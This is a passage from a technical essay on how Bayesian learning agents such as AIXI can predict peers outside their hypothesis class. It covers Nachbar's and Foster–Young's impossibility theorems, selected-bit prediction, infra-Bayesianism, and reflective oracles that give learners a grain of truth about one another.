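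Practical versions of AIXI can't avoid the problem by approximating ξ. Sterkenburg points out that anyone who uses a limit-computable predictor has to decide when to stop refining a guess and act on it. If a program makes that decision, the resulting predictor is computable and Putnam's opponent defeats it. *A Dilemma for Solomonoff Prediction* (2022) similarly concludes that no computable approximation has the same long-run behaviour as ξ.

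These limits apply mostly to peers that are at least as powerful as the learner. A learner that can run two billion steps can very accurately model a peer that uses a thousand, however strangely the peer reasons.

### Nachbar's theorem

Economists faced a different form of this problem. Kalai and Lehrer's convergence theorem left open whether reasonable beliefs would contain a grain of truth. John Nachbar's *Prediction, Optimization, and Learning in Repeated Games* (1997) gave a largely negative answer, and his *Beliefs in Repeated Games* (2005) gave a more general one.

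His standard example translates easily into matching pennies. Each player is certain that the other flips a coin with a fixed but unknown bias, and initially considers every bias equally likely. If the mismatcher has shown 6 heads in 10 rounds, the matcher puts the chance of another heads at 7/12, so it plays heads with probability 1. After enough tails, it will switch to playing tails with probability 1. The mismatcher reasons in the same way. Neither player is flipping a biased coin, so both are wrong about the kind of opponent they face. Nachbar says it is as if each player were certain of being more sophisticated than the other.

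The theorem generalises this example. Each player has a set of strategies that the other considers possible. Wyeth and colleagues list the conditions that these sets cannot satisfy together:

- Learnability: if both players use strategies from these sets, each learns to predict the other's moves.
- Caution and symmetry: if a set contains a strategy, it also contains simple variations, such as the same strategy with heads and tails swapped, and the other player's set contains the equivalent strategies.
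- Purity: for every strategy that randomises, the set contains a deterministic one that only makes moves to which the randomising strategy gives more than some fixed minimum probability.
- Consistency: each player's set contains a best response, or something very close to one, to that player's own beliefs.

Nachbar's proof uses what he calls an evil twin. For a deterministic strategy of the matcher, an evil twin is the mismatcher's strategy that always plays the opposite coin. The contradiction then takes four steps:

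1. By consistency, the matcher's set contains a strategy s that is a best response to its beliefs. If s randomises, purity supplies a deterministic version that is nearly as good, because a player randomises only between moves that it values almost equally.
2. The evil twin of s performs the same calculation as s and swaps heads and tails at the end. By caution and symmetry, it belongs to the mismatcher's set.
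3. Suppose the mismatcher actually plays the evil twin. By learnability, the matcher learns to predict its moves, and so comes to expect a loss in every round.
4. The matcher could expect to win half the rounds by flipping a fair coin instead. So s is not a best response, which contradicts the first step.

Learnability matters in the third step because without it the matcher could keep losing and keep expecting its luck to change.

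Giving up any one requirement makes it possible to satisfy the others. The set of strategies that flip a coin of fixed bias is learnable and cautious, but it doesn't contain the players' best responses. If each player is certain that the other flips a fair coin, and both do, both predict correctly and play best responses. But those beliefs aren't cautious, since they exclude even an opponent that always plays heads. The set of all strategies is cautious and contains every best response, but no beliefs can make it learnable, by another diagonal argument.

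The set of all strategies up to some complexity limit satisfies caution, symmetry and purity, provided the limit is the same for both players. One such set contains every strategy that a computer program can carry out. If two players have beliefs that would let them learn any strategy in that set, the theorem implies that their best responses are not computable. AIXI is likewise not among its own hypotheses, but this proof doesn't depend on how AIXI weights them.

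The theorem applies to players of any patience only in games where a player can guarantee itself more by mixing its moves than by making a single move that the opponent foresees. In matching pennies, mixing guarantees one half and a single foreseen move guarantees zero. Rock-paper-scissors and many coordination games also qualify. The prisoner's dilemma does not, because defecting guarantees 1 and mixing guarantees no more. That is why the grim triggers could be both learnable and consistent.

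Nachbar's result shows that players with cautious beliefs cannot both predict each other and play rationally. This holds even if they aim only for nearly optimal play, a case the 1997 paper had left largely open. The theorem limits which Bayesian models anyone can construct, as *Belief Learning* stresses, but it doesn't show that actual players will fail. *Belief Learning* also stresses that variants of the fixed-bias model converge to equilibrium in many games even though the players' beliefs about each other are false.

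Learnability may also be a stronger requirement than Kalai and Lehrer's conclusion needs, since it covers every strategy that the players consider possible. Norman (2022) argues that only optimal play has to be learnable, and that this weaker requirement is compatible with consistency in many of the games that Nachbar's theorem covers, including coordination games. This objection seems fair, because an evil twin is a threat only if somebody would play it. In a coordination game, a player that always mismatches also hurts itself. In matching pennies, however, the evil twin is the mismatcher's best response to the matcher's strategy, so a rational mismatcher would play it if it could.

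### Foster and Young's theorem

Nachbar's theorem depends on what the players consider possible. *On the Impossibility of Predicting the Behavior of Rational Agents* (Foster and Young, 2001) instead makes the payoffs slightly uncertain, and places no restrictions on the players' prior beliefs or how they learn.

In their illustration, two people play matching pennies for snacks. Depending on how the coins fall, one player buys the other an ice cream, a milkshake, a coke or a bag of chips. Neither knows exactly how much the other likes each snack. In the formal version, nature adds a small random number to every payoff once, before the game starts. The numbers come from a continuous distribution that both players know, but each player sees only its own payoffs.

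Suppose the mismatcher's payoffs turn out as follows:

| | Matcher plays heads | Matcher plays tails |
|---|---|---|
| Mismatcher plays heads | 0.003 | 0.998 |
| Mismatcher plays tails | 1.004 | −0.001 |

If the mismatcher assigns probability q to the matcher playing heads, its expected payoff is 0.003q + 0.998(1 − q) from playing heads and 1.004q − 0.001(1 − q) from playing tails. The two are equal only when q is 0.4995. At any other q, a perfectly rational mismatcher that cares only about the current round plays one side with certainty.

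The mismatcher's forecast cannot adjust to equal this number, because it depends only on the mismatcher's initial beliefs and the coins so far. Neither contains information about the mismatcher's own payoffs that would help it forecast the matcher. After ten rounds there are 4¹⁰ possible histories, about a million, and each leads to one forecast. Over the whole game, the possible forecasts form a countable list. The number at which the mismatcher is indifferent comes from a continuous distribution, so the probability that it is on the list is zero. The same is true of the matcher, so with probability 1 neither player ever randomises.

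But if neither player randomizes, they can't both predict well. A matcher that expects heads will play heads, and a mismatcher that predicts this will play tails, so the matcher's prediction is wrong. In every round at least one of them is badly wrong, as with the two AIXIs.

The proof is harder for patient players, because they may accept a worse round now to influence later ones. Foster and Young show that if both players predict well, neither can expect to gain much over an even result. If one player favoured heads or tails too strongly, the other would foresee and exploit it, so both must randomise for many rounds in a row. During such a stretch, a player must be indifferent between playing heads throughout and playing tails throughout. If the stretch is long enough, the difference in value between these two plans rises with one combination of the player's payoffs, so at most one value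 of that combination makes the difference zero. A continuous distribution gives that value probability zero.

The theorem therefore holds however patient the players are, as long as they discount the future at all. If the random additions are small enough, for almost every draw of the payoffs at least one player never learns to predict the other, and play never comes close to a Nash equilibrium. Foster and Young count a player as having learned if its average squared forecasting error tends to zero, so a player who has learned can still make occasional mistakes. In their published abstract, they describe forecasts that differ substantially from the true probabilities a positive fraction of the time.

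Like Nachbar's theorem, this result rules out only the combination of prediction and rational play. A player that flips a fair coin whatever its payoffs is easy to predict, but it isn't perfectly rational, since one side is almost always slightly better. In the example above, if the mismatcher expects heads with probability one half, flipping a coin instead of choosing the better side lowers its expected payoff by only about 0.0005 per round. Foster and Young's argument requires players who won't accept even that small a loss, whereas Nachbar's also works for players who will. This makes Nachbar's theorem more troubling for real agents.

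The argument also depends on drawing the payoffs from a continuous distribution. It would fail if the payoffs could take only countably many values, each with positive probability. Wyeth and colleagues use this fact, together with a class that violates purity, to avoid both theorems.

One can also dispute what counts as failing to predict. Foster and Young compare each forecast with what the opponent intends to do, so a 50% forecast of heads looks poor if the opponent is certain to play heads. But the opponent's intention depends on payoffs that the forecaster has never seen. *Belief Learning* describes cases in which each player's forecasts become as good as those of someone who knows how the opponent's strategy depends on its payoffs, but not the payoffs themselves. To that person the opponent's moves look random, even though the opponent never randomizes.

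## What can still be learned about an agent outside the class

AIXI can still predict a peer well when no hypothesis in its class describes the peer exactly, as long as some hypothesis describes it roughly. AIXI's forecasts are then nearly as good as that hypothesis's on every possible history, however the peer chooses its moves. This guarantee covers only forecasts, and it is much harder to say when an agent will act well towards such a peer.

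### A bound that holds on every history

The bound concerns log loss, the measure in bits used earlier for Putnam's opponent, added up over all steps. For every history and every hypothesis ν in the class,

total loss of ξ ≤ total loss of ν + K(ν)

The derivation is short:

1. By dominance, ξ gives the history at least 2^(−K(ν)) times the probability that ν gives it.
2. Taking −log₂ of both sides reverses the inequality and turns the factor 2^(−K(ν)) into an added K(ν).
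3. The probability of a history is the product of its one-step probabilities, so −log₂ of it is the sum of the one-step losses.

The proof does not assume a true environment or average over histories, so the bound holds even if the peer is not representable. Sterkenburg proves the bound for Bayesian mixtures with any positive weights, with −log₂ w(ν) in place of K(ν).

Suppose a mismatcher follows an uncomputable rule, but a 500-bit hypothesis correctly predicts its side of the coin 90% of the time. If the hypothesis gives probability 0.9 to the side it predicts, it loses about 0.47 bits per round. Over 10,000 rounds, ξ loses at most 500/10,000 = 0.05 bits per round more, so its loss is at most about 0.52 bits per round. Always forecasting one half would lose 1 bit per round. Over a million rounds, ξ's extra loss is at most 0.0005 bits per round.

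Sterkenburg points out that ξ's forecasts need not converge to the right answers, even when some hypothesis's forecasts do. If that hypothesis's errors shrink slowly enough, its total loss can be unlimited. The bound then allows ξ an unlimited loss too, which could come from occasional large mistakes.

### An opponent that looks random

If the mismatcher evaluates ξ and always plays the side to which ξ assigns the lower probability, ξ loses at least one bit every round. After t rounds ξ has lost at least t bits, so by the bound every hypothesis ν in the class has lost at least t − K(ν) bits. For example, a hypothesis with K(ν) = 500 loses at least 9,500 bits in the first 10,000 rounds, while a fair-coin forecast loses exactly 10,000.

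The same limit applies to guesses. A 500-bit rule can guess the coin correctly at most about 63% of the time over 10,000 rounds, and about 51.3% over a million. These figures ignore the few bits needed to state the rule's success rate. No computable predictor does appreciably better than coin-flipping in the long run. The opponent's coin sequence satisfies Martin-Löf's standard definition of randomness, although one sentence can specify it.

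ξ's own forecasts also approach one half. If the fair-coin hypothesis takes 5 bits to describe, ξ loses at most t + 5 bits in t rounds. Since it loses at least 1 bit in each, everything it loses beyond that adds up to at most 5 bits over the whole game. ξ ends up treating the opponent as a fair coin. This is wrong, but no hypothesis in the class predicts appreciably better.

### Good forecasts and bad decisions

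A matcher that acts on these forecasts always plays the side that ξ considers more likely given the mismatcher's past coins. The mismatcher always plays the other side, so the matcher loses every round. Yet the forecasts approach one half, so the matcher keeps expecting to win about half the time. If it ignored the forecasts and flipped a fair coin, it would win half the time. The matcher's choices depend on tiny differences between two nearly equal probabilities, and the mismatcher can see those differences.

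Rare errors can also do a lot of harm, because log loss measures how surprising an event is, not how much it matters. *Performance guarantees in classical learning theory and infra-Bayesianism* illustrates this with an agent that acts on a series of false promises. In a version with a neighbour, the agent gives up one point a day because the neighbour promises a large reward on day 10 for doing so. When nothing arrives, the neighbour apologises and promises a larger reward on day 20, then on day 40, and so on. Only seven promises fall due in the first 1,000 days. An agent that expects a reward on those seven days and none on the others is right on 993 days, but it gives up a point every day.

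In the original example, the promises come in Morse code, and the agent obeys them for a fixed share of its expected lifetime, however long that is. This requires a prior that gives a lot of weight to the promise being true this time and very little to any other source of such messages. The essay calls that prior contrived and leaves open whether a prior that favours short programs could lead to the same behaviour.

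An ordinary liar is computable, so ξ would learn to predict him. But suppose the wording and timing of the neighbour's promises follow no computable rule, and the only regularity is that he never keeps them. To stop paying, the agent would have to learn this regularity without being able to represent the rest of his behaviour.

### Peers that follow a rule only part of the time

*Universal Prediction of Selected Bits* (Lattimore, Hutter and Gavane, 2011) studies this kind of learning. Its main example is a sequence of bits in pairs, such as 00 11 11 00 11, in which the second bit of each pair copies the first. A child would soon learn to predict the second bits, even though the first bits can be anything, including the output of an uncomputable process.

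The log-loss bound doesn't show that ξ will learn to predict the copied bits. The hypothesis "the first bit is a coin flip and the second copies it" loses one bit per pair, and ξ loses at most K more in total. But if the first bits are partly predictable, ξ can lose less than one bit on average on them, and the bound allows it to lose the difference on the copies.

Whether ξ learns the rule depends on whether it is normalised. Because ξ is a semimeasure, it leaves some probability for the sequence to stop. Normalising ξ removes this probability by dividing the probabilities of the two possible next bits by their sum. For example, probabilities of 1/2 and 1/4 become 2/3 and 1/3.

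Lattimore and colleagues proved that normalised ξ learns every computable deterministic rule that, given the history so far, either predicts the next bit or abstains. If the rule makes infinitely many predictions on the actual sequence and all of them are correct, the probability that normalised ξ assigns to the predicted bits tends to 1, whatever the other bits are.

Without normalisation, ξ can fail even on copied bits. An adversary can choose the first bits so that ξ keeps expecting the sequence to stop:

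1. Choose a number n and start with an empty string. Run a program that approximates ξ from below.
2. Whenever the program finds that ξ gives more than 2^(−n) to the string followed by some bit, append the other bit. Each time, the string leaves behind more than 2^(−n) of ξ's probability, so this can happen fewer than 2^n times.
3. When the string stops growing, ξ gives its two possible continuations at most 2 · 2^(−n) together. But ξ gives the string itself about 2^(−K(n)), because anyone who knows n can generate it.

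If n is 30 and takes 10 bits to describe, then, ignoring constant factors, ξ gives the string a probability of about 2^(−10) and its continuations at most 2^(−29). Under ξ, the odds are therefore about 500,000 to 1 that no further bit will appear. The adversary joins such strings together for larger and larger n, then writes every bit twice. On this sequence, ξ's probability for the copied bit falls short of 1 by at least a fixed amount infinitely often.

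This failure is mild. Lattimore and colleagues note that the probability of the correct bit always stays above some positive constant, and normalising removes the shortfall without making the forecasts any harder to compute.

Their proof that normalised ξ succeeds relies on a theorem they knew only from private communication. Bauwens and Kuznetsov (2026), in *Solomonoff induction of selected bits and online classification*, could not find a public version of that theorem and give a different proof, which also bounds the errors. For a rule that takes k bits to describe, the squared errors on the bits it predicts add up to at most a constant times k⁴ · 4^k, so the errors must tend to zero. But k⁴ · 4^k is about 10¹⁷ when k is 20, whereas if 20 bits describe the whole environment, the expected sum of squared errors is at most about 7 plus a constant. Bauwens and Kuznetsov don't know whether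 the exponential growth can be avoided.

A much better bound holds when the rule classifies items one at a time and its program runs within a fixed time limit. The squared errors then add up to at most a constant times k³(log k)⁴. For example, if a peer labels films as colour or black-and-white, a learner can pick up the peer's rule without a model of where the films come from, which could be far more complicated than the rule.

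### Reading an unrepresentable peer

The mismatcher who plays heads in round n if the nth program eventually halts is not in AIXI's class. But suppose he scratches his left ear before playing heads and his right ear before playing tails. His gestures are as uncomputable as his coins, but each coin follows from the gesture by a simple rule. A matcher that uses normalised ξ will learn that rule, and can win nearly every round if it sees the gesture before it plays. In the same way, it can learn that the neighbour never keeps a promise.

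A learner can also find out how the world works by watching an agent that it can't represent. For example, a second AIXI might press one of two buttons, each of which lights its own lamp. The learner may never be able to predict which button the second AIXI will press, but it can learn which lamp each button lights. To use this knowledge, it still has to infer that the buttons will do the same when it presses them.

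If the halting player makes no gestures, the theorem doesn't help. A rule that runs the nth program and predicts heads once it halts will neither predict nor abstain if the program never halts. The theorem requires a rule that always does one or the other on the actual history, and Lattimore and colleagues suspect that the result fails without this condition.

They also left open what happens if the rule is only probabilistic, for example if the gesture matches the coin two thirds of the time. Wyeth and Hutter think the positive result is unlikely to extend to this case, while *Performance guarantees in classical learning theory and infra-Bayesianism* conjectures that it does.

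The natural proof would compare ξ with a hypothesis that follows the rule where it applies and copies ξ's forecasts elsewhere. This hypothesis may not be in ξ's class, because no program can approximate ξ's forecasts from below. If it were in the class, the log-loss bound would limit ξ's excess loss on the rule's bits alone, since the two have equal losses on all other bits.

*Solomonoff Induction with Reflective Oracles* (Kusum, 2026) makes this proof work for a different predictor. Its hypotheses can query a reflective oracle, which answers questions about the output probabilities of programs, including programs that query the oracle. The predictor's class therefore includes hypotheses built from its own forecasts. For a probabilistic rule that takes k bits to describe, the expected sum of squared errors is at most about 0.35k plus a constant, so the bound grows linearly with k instead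 of exponentially. This result does not settle the question for ordinary ξ.

### Joint AIXI

Wyeth and Hutter apply the theorems on selected bits to joint AIXI. Unlike ordinary AIXI, this agent uses a single mixture to predict its actions and percepts together, as if the same laws produced both. No hypothesis in its class describes the process that produces its actions, so Wyeth and Hutter consider the worst case, in which an adversary chooses them.

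The test environment is about as simple as possible, since each percept just copies the action before it. Ordinary AIXI has this environment in its class, so it always gives the observed percepts at least a fixed positive probability, whatever the actions are. But the probability joint AIXI gives the percepts falls to zero on at least one sequence of actions. Normalising the joint mixture solves this problem, and joint AIXI then learns to predict every deterministic environment in AIXI's class that keeps producing percepts.

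But an adversary doesn't choose a real agent's actions. Wyeth and Hutter don't know whether joint AIXI would ever choose the harmful sequence itself, or whether it would behave well in reasonable environments.

### Beliefs that never settle

A Bayesian's beliefs about an unrepresentable peer may also keep changing forever. In 1966 the statistician Robert Berk proved a theorem about posterior weights when none of the hypotheses is true. It assumes that the observations are independent draws from one fixed distribution and that the hypotheses also model them as independent draws. Its main technical conditions are that the likelihood varies smoothly between neighbouring hypotheses, extreme hypotheses don't fit too well, and the prior puts weight near every hypothesis. The posterior weight then concentrates on the hypotheses with the smallest Kullback–Leibler divergence from the truth, and therefore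 the lowest expected log loss.

Suppose a mismatcher flips a fair coin, and a learner considers only two hypotheses, that the chance of heads is 40% or that it is 70%. The expected losses of these hypotheses are about 1.03 and 1.13 bits per flip, respectively. The odds in favour of 40% grow by a factor of 2^0.096 per flip on average, and after 1,000 flips they are typically around 2^96 to 1. The learner becomes certain that the chance of heads is 40%, which is false but closer to the truth than 70%.

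If two hypotheses are equally close, the theorem doesn't determine how the weight is split between them. Suppose the learner gives equal prior weight to a coin's chance of heads being 1/3 and to it being 2/3. Each heads doubles the odds in favour of 2/3 and each tails halves them, so the odds are always 2^(heads − tails). If the coin is fair, heads minus tails is a random walk, which with probability 1 crosses zero infinitely often and goes arbitrarily far in both directions.

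The learner therefore keeps switching between the two hypotheses, and it is usually almost certain of the one it currently favors. After 10,000 flips, the chance that it is more than 99.9% sure of one of them is about 93%. Its forecasts are still tolerable, since either hypothesis loses only about 0.085 bits per flip more than the truth. But when it believes in 2/3, it will pay up to 67 cents for a ticket that is worth 50 cents, and after it switches to the other hypothesis, it will overpay for the opposite bet.

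AIXI avoids this mistake because its class contains the fair coin. Berk's theorem also doesn't apply to a peer that reacts or learns, because its moves are not independent draws. But the log-loss bound doesn't prevent similar swings when AIXI faces a peer outside its class. Two hypotheses could predict the peer equally well, one describing a clumsy friend and the other a careless enemy, and AIXI might be almost certain of each in turn.

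### Hypotheses that leave things open

All the hypotheses so far give a probability to everything that could happen. Vanessa Kosoy has proposed using incomplete hypotheses, which describe only part of the world. "The coin matches the gesture at least 60% of the time" is an example, since it doesn't constrain the gestures. Formally, an incomplete hypothesis is a convex set of probability distributions, meaning a set that contains every mixture of its members.

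In *Forecasting using incomplete models*, Kosoy (2017) constructs a forecaster for any countable set of incomplete hypotheses. If one of these hypotheses is true of the process that generates the observations, the forecasts come to agree with that hypothesis. The convergence is weaker than in Blackwell and Dubins's theorem. Kusum shows that the predictor with a reflective oracle also learns incomplete hypotheses if they set computable upper and lower limits on the probability of the next bit.

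A forecast that leaves some things unspecified doesn't determine what the agent should do. Kosoy's later theory, infra-Bayesianism, evaluates each policy by the worst case that a hypothesis (called a "law") allows. The agent acts as if it were playing against an opponent, nicknamed Murphy, who knows the agent's policy and does as much harm as the law permits.

Suppose that in each round a peer decides whether to leave a prize behind each of two doors, and the agent can open one. The law is that in every round the left door has at least a 70% chance of hiding a prize and the right door at least a 40% chance. The peer's choices need not follow any other rule. In the worst case, the agent can expect 0.7 prizes per round from the left door and 0.4 from the right, so it should open the left one.

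An agent that starts with many possible laws can learn to do this. *Performance guarantees in classical learning theory and infra-Bayesianism* gives a simple method for laws in which the limits depend only on the current action. The agent usually takes the action with the best average result so far and tries the others at ever longer intervals. Whatever the peer does within the limits, the left door's long-run average stays at 0.7 or more, so the agent's does too. If, in addition, the right door pays at least 90% of the time and this law is in the agent's class, the agent will earn at least 0.9 on average in the long run. Kosoy has proved a similar result for worlds with finitely many states, as long as the agent can always get from any state to any other.

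This guarantee holds even if the true environment is outside the class, as long as it obeys one of the laws. An ordinary Bayesian has no comparable guarantee for its rewards when the true environment is outside its class.

### The price of assuming the worst

The guarantee is weak if the world is better for the agent than its laws require. An example from the same essay, with invented penalties, shows why. A peer controls a light, and the agent loses 10 points each turn the light is on. The agent can also press a useless button, which loses it 1 point. The peer turns the light on in turns whose number is not divisible by any square larger than 1, which is about 60.8% of turns. Suppose the agent follows a flawed policy of pressing the button for as long as the light follows this pattern.

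If the agent's only law is that anything can happen, Murphy's best move is to leave the light on permanently, so that the agent loses 10 points per turn. If Murphy instead followed the pattern to exploit the flaw, the agent would lose only 6.08 + 1 = 7.08 points per turn. The flaw therefore doesn't make the worst case worse, and the policy counts as optimal. But the real peer does follow the pattern, so the agent needlessly loses a point every turn for ever.

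Adding a partial law fixes this. The agent also considers the law that the light stays off in turns divisible by 4 or 9. Under this law, Murphy can have the light on in two thirds of turns, which makes the agent lose 6.67 points per turn. The agent loses 7.08 if Murphy exploits the flaw, so Murphy would now do so. An agent that has learned to do well under this law therefore can't have the flaw, even though the law describes only part of the pattern.

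The agent therefore needs laws that account for most of the good things that happen to it, and nobody knows how detailed they have to be. A general law such as "everything I can't explain lowers my score by at most 2 points per turn on average" needs a time frame. If the average is over a fixed number of turns, good and bad runs that keep getting longer would eventually break the law. If it is over the agent's whole life, testing the law could take a large part of that life.

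Infra-Bayesianism shares some of the problems of ordinary Bayesian agents. It has no good account of traps, finding the best policy usually takes too much computation, and a contrived prior can still make the agent obey false promises. The essay describes the guarantees proved so far as "pretty weak", though an improvement on classical learning theory.

Assuming the worst is especially harmful when a peer is trying to help. Suppose a neighbour with a private satellite feed announces tomorrow's weather and is right 90% of the time, in a pattern that no hypothesis in the agent's class describes. If the class includes the law "each announcement is right with probability at least 80%", the agent can learn to rely on the neighbour to that extent. Without such a law, the agent has to allow for a neighbour who is accurate only until it starts to trust the announcements, so it may never use them.

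## Reflective oracles: a class that contains its own learners

Two AIXIs cannot represent each other, and adding more powerful environments to the class only calls for a more powerful learner.

A reflective oracle ends this regress by answering some questions at random. It makes possible a class of strategies that contains every computable strategy, as well as a mixture that dominates the class and best responses to that mixture. Learners in this class can have a grain of truth about one another, provided they all use the same oracle.

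### Questions about programs that ask questions

In *Reflective Oracles*, Fallenstein, Taylor and Christiano (2015) wanted a game theory that treats players as ordinary parts of the world. Suppose the two players in matching pennies are programs with unlimited computing power, and each has the other's source code. The mismatcher could run the matcher's program to predict its move, but that program starts by running the mismatcher's, so neither run ever finishes. A device that determines which ordinary programs halt wouldn't help, because the players would use the device too, and it can't in general predict programs that use it.

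A reflective oracle is a device that can. A query to it consists of a program, a history and a fraction p, and it asks whether the program's probability of playing heads after that history is greater than p. The program in the query may itself query the oracle. If the program always halts and plays heads or tails, the oracle must follow these rules:

- If the probability of heads is greater than p, the answer is yes.
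- If it is less than p, the answer is no.
- If it is exactly p, the answer may be either, and the oracle may randomise.

Each call gets a fresh answer, so two programs that make the same query at an exact tie can get different answers.

The third rule deals with programs that do the opposite of what the oracle predicts. One such program queries the oracle about whether it is more likely than not to play heads, then plays tails if the answer is yes and heads if it is no. (A standard technique lets a program refer to its own source code.) If its probability of heads were above 1/2, the answer would always be yes and it would always play tails. If the probability were below 1/2, the answer would always be no and it would always play heads. Both cases are contradictions, so the probability must be exactly 1/2, and the oracle must answer yes half the time. *Embedded Universal Predictive Intelligence*,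 a later work on agents that model themselves, notes that every valid reflective oracle must answer this query the same way.

Fallenstein and colleagues use a fixed-point theorem to prove that one oracle can obey the rules for all programs at once, which is not obvious. They start from a table of answers to all possible queries, work out how every program would behave given those answers, and ask which tables would be correct for that behaviour. The theorem guarantees that some table is correct for the behaviour it produces.

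Some programs never halt. Suppose a program plays heads with probability 1/2, plays tails with probability 1/4, and otherwise runs forever. The oracle must answer as if the probability of heads were some number q between 1/2 and 3/4, answering yes for every p below q and no for every p above it. In effect, it divides the missing quarter between heads and tails. The rules don't fix this division, so it can differ between reflective oracles. Anyone with access to the oracle can find q by repeatedly halving the range, and ten queries locate it to within about a thousandth. Wyeth and colleagues call the resulting strategy the completion of the program.

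### One round of matching pennies

Players can also use the oracle to choose their moves. In Fallenstein and colleagues' method, a player constructs a program that outputs heads with probability

(1 + value of heads − value of tails) / 2

and asks the oracle whether this is greater than 1/2. The player plays heads if the answer is yes and tails if it is no. When one move is better, the player chooses it, and when the two are equally good, the oracle's answer breaks the tie.

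Let a be the probability that the matcher plays heads, and b the probability that the mismatcher does. For the matcher, heads is worth b and tails is worth 1 − b, so the formula gives b. For the mismatcher, heads is worth 1 − a and tails is worth a, so the formula gives 1 − a. If b were greater than 1/2, the matcher would always play heads. The mismatcher would then always play tails, so b would be 0, which is a contradiction. If b were less than 1/2, the same reasoning would make it 1. So b is 1/2, and by a similar argument so is a. Both players therefore choose at random, although their programs contain no instruction to do so.

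Fallenstein and colleagues prove that players of this kind always play a Nash equilibrium, and that for every Nash equilibrium of such a game, some reflective oracle makes the players play it. For example, if two players each choose heads or tails and both win when their choices match, the game has three equilibria: both play heads, both play tails, or both flip fair coins. The game and the players' programs allow all three, so the oracle determines which one they play.

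### A class with a grain of truth

Those players know each other's programs from the start, whereas a learner has to find out what its peers do. Leike, Taylor and Fallenstein used reflective oracles in 2016 to build a class for learners, and Wyeth and colleagues, including Leike and Taylor, later gave a fuller proof. They fix one reflective oracle O and take the class of all strategies that a program with access to O can carry out. All players draw on this class, which I will call the reflective class.

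The proof has three steps.

1. A program can list the class. It lists all programs, including those that sometimes run forever, and the oracle completes each of them into a proper strategy. A program that tries to differ from everything on the list is on the list too, and when it reaches its own entry it can only flip a coin.
2. The class contains a strategy ζ that dominates every strategy in it.
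3. The class contains a best response to the belief that the other players follow ζ.

AIXI's mixture fails at the second step. A weighted sum of all strategies dominates each of them, but a player needs next-move probabilities, which are ratios that a program may be unable to approximate from below. Wyeth and colleagues solve this with a program Q that refers to its own source code. Q needs the probability of the moves so far as its denominator, and it gets this by querying the oracle about Q. Q never runs itself, so there is no infinite loop. Once Q can calculate the denominator to any accuracy, it can approximate the ratio from below, which is enough to choose moves with those probabilities. The oracle then completes Q to give ζ.

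An example with invented numbers shows why ζ dominates the class. Suppose ζ gives the moves so far a probability of 1/100, and the weighted sum gives those moves followed by heads a probability of 1/200. Q then plays heads with probability (1/200)/(1/100) = 1/2, and completion can only raise this. So ζ gives the longer sequence a probability of at least 1/100 × 1/2 = 1/200, which is no less than the weighted sum gives it. The same holds after every further move.

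In the third step, a program with the oracle can calculate the value of each move to any accuracy, but it can't detect an exact tie. The same difficulty makes AIXI's exact choices hard to compute. Here the player doesn't need to detect ties, because it queries the oracle as in the one-round game, and either answer leads to a best move if there is a tie.

The class now includes even Putnam's opponent, the mismatcher. Before each round, the mismatcher asks the oracle whether ζ gives heads a probability above 1/2, then plays tails if the answer is yes and heads if no. Whenever ζ's forecast is not exactly 1/2, ζ has given the actual outcome a probability below 1/2, so its squared error is more than 1/2. But ζ dominates this mismatcher, which bounds ζ's expected total squared error. If the mismatcher takes 500 bits to describe and ζ uses the usual weights, that total is at most about 347, so the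 expected number of such rounds is below 700. In every other round, the forecast is exactly 1/2 and the oracle's random answer determines the outcome.

### Players who know the game

With this class, Wyeth and colleagues can apply Kalai and Lehrer's theorem. The players play an infinitely repeated game with computable payoffs. Each knows its own payoffs, sees every move, believes that each opponent independently follows ζ, and plays a best response from the class. Then for every ε > 0, with probability 1, play eventually stays ε-close to that of an ε-Nash equilibrium. In matching pennies, if the players care almost entirely about the current round, both end up choosing heads or tails with nearly equal probability.

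This is surprising because a Bayesian player always has a deterministic best response, so it never has to randomise. But computing that response typically requires more than the oracle. The best response inside the class lets the oracle break ties between actions, and the players' beliefs move towards forecasts that produce such ties.

The players don't start by assuming an equilibrium. Wyeth and colleagues give the example of a rock-paper-scissors player whose opponent has usually chosen rock. A Bayesian would naturally play paper instead of choosing each move a third of the time. Equilibrium emerges only when all the players learn about one another in this way.

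Leike and colleagues claimed in 2016 that Kalai and Lehrer's result followed immediately from their construction. According to the later paper, they neither proved this nor explicitly built the class of strategies it requires. They also wrote that every player must know that the others are Bayesian, but it is enough for the others' strategies to belong to the class. The later paper also handles more than two actions directly, whereas the earlier one used binary codes. No journal had yet published the revised version when *New Paper on Reflective Oracles & Grain of Truth Problem* announced it. The announcement also corrects a slip in one of the appendix proofs.

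### Players who don't know the game

Kalai and Lehrer's theorem doesn't cover players who must also learn the rules. Leike and colleagues give an example in which two such players never approach an equilibrium, even though both have a grain of truth and predict their rewards correctly. They are playing matching pennies, but neither knows what the game is, or even that there is an opponent. The matcher repeats heads, heads, tails forever and wins two thirds of the rounds, while the mismatcher always plays heads and wins the other third. Either could win every round by adapting to the other, but each has a dogmatic prior in favour of its own routine.

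Thompson sampling avoids this by acting on hypotheses that the agent considers unlikely. The method, which William Thompson proposed in 1933, works as follows:

1. Draw one environment at random, with probabilities equal to the current posterior weights.
2. Follow the best policy for that environment for one effective horizon, a stretch long enough to include nearly all of the remaining discounted reward.
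3. Update the weights on everything observed, and draw again.

If rewards lose 10% of their value with each step of delay, a horizon of 44 steps covers all but 1% of the remaining value. The agent therefore continues an experiment long enough for it to yield rewards. The fraction of value left out shrinks towards zero over time, so the horizons grow.

In the earlier example, AIXI stayed at its desk because it assigned a probability of about 91% to the lever being a trap. A Thompson sampler with the same beliefs would draw an environment without that trap about once in 11 draws, and would then pull the lever. The first prize would rule out the trap for good. But if the trap were real, the agent would lose all future reward, a risk that AIXI avoids by staying at its desk.

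In the second convergence theorem, all players use Thompson sampling over the environments that programs with O can generate. For every ε > 0, the probability that a player's strategy is within ε of a best response tends to 1. This holds in every computable game, including games that never repeat. The proof has to show that a program with O can implement Thompson sampling. Each player's environment, which includes the other samplers, then belongs to the class that the player is learning about.

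The theorem does not cover AIXI's usual weights. Wyeth and colleagues require weights that sum to exactly one and that a program with access to O can calculate, but AIXI's usual weights sum to less than one, so a draw from them may return no environment. Players may also remain wrong about how a peer would react to a move that nobody makes, as in Kalai and Lehrer's theorem.

### How the class avoids the impossibility theorems

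The reflective class escapes Nachbar's theorem by violating purity, the requirement that every randomising strategy have a suitable deterministic counterpart in the class. Wyeth and colleagues describe a strategy that has none. Number the programs, and in round t ask the oracle whether program t is more likely than not to play heads, then do the opposite. Every deterministic strategy in the class has some number k. In round k, it makes a move to which the contrary strategy gives probability zero. (The contrary strategy has a number too. When it reaches its own, it flips a fair coin.)

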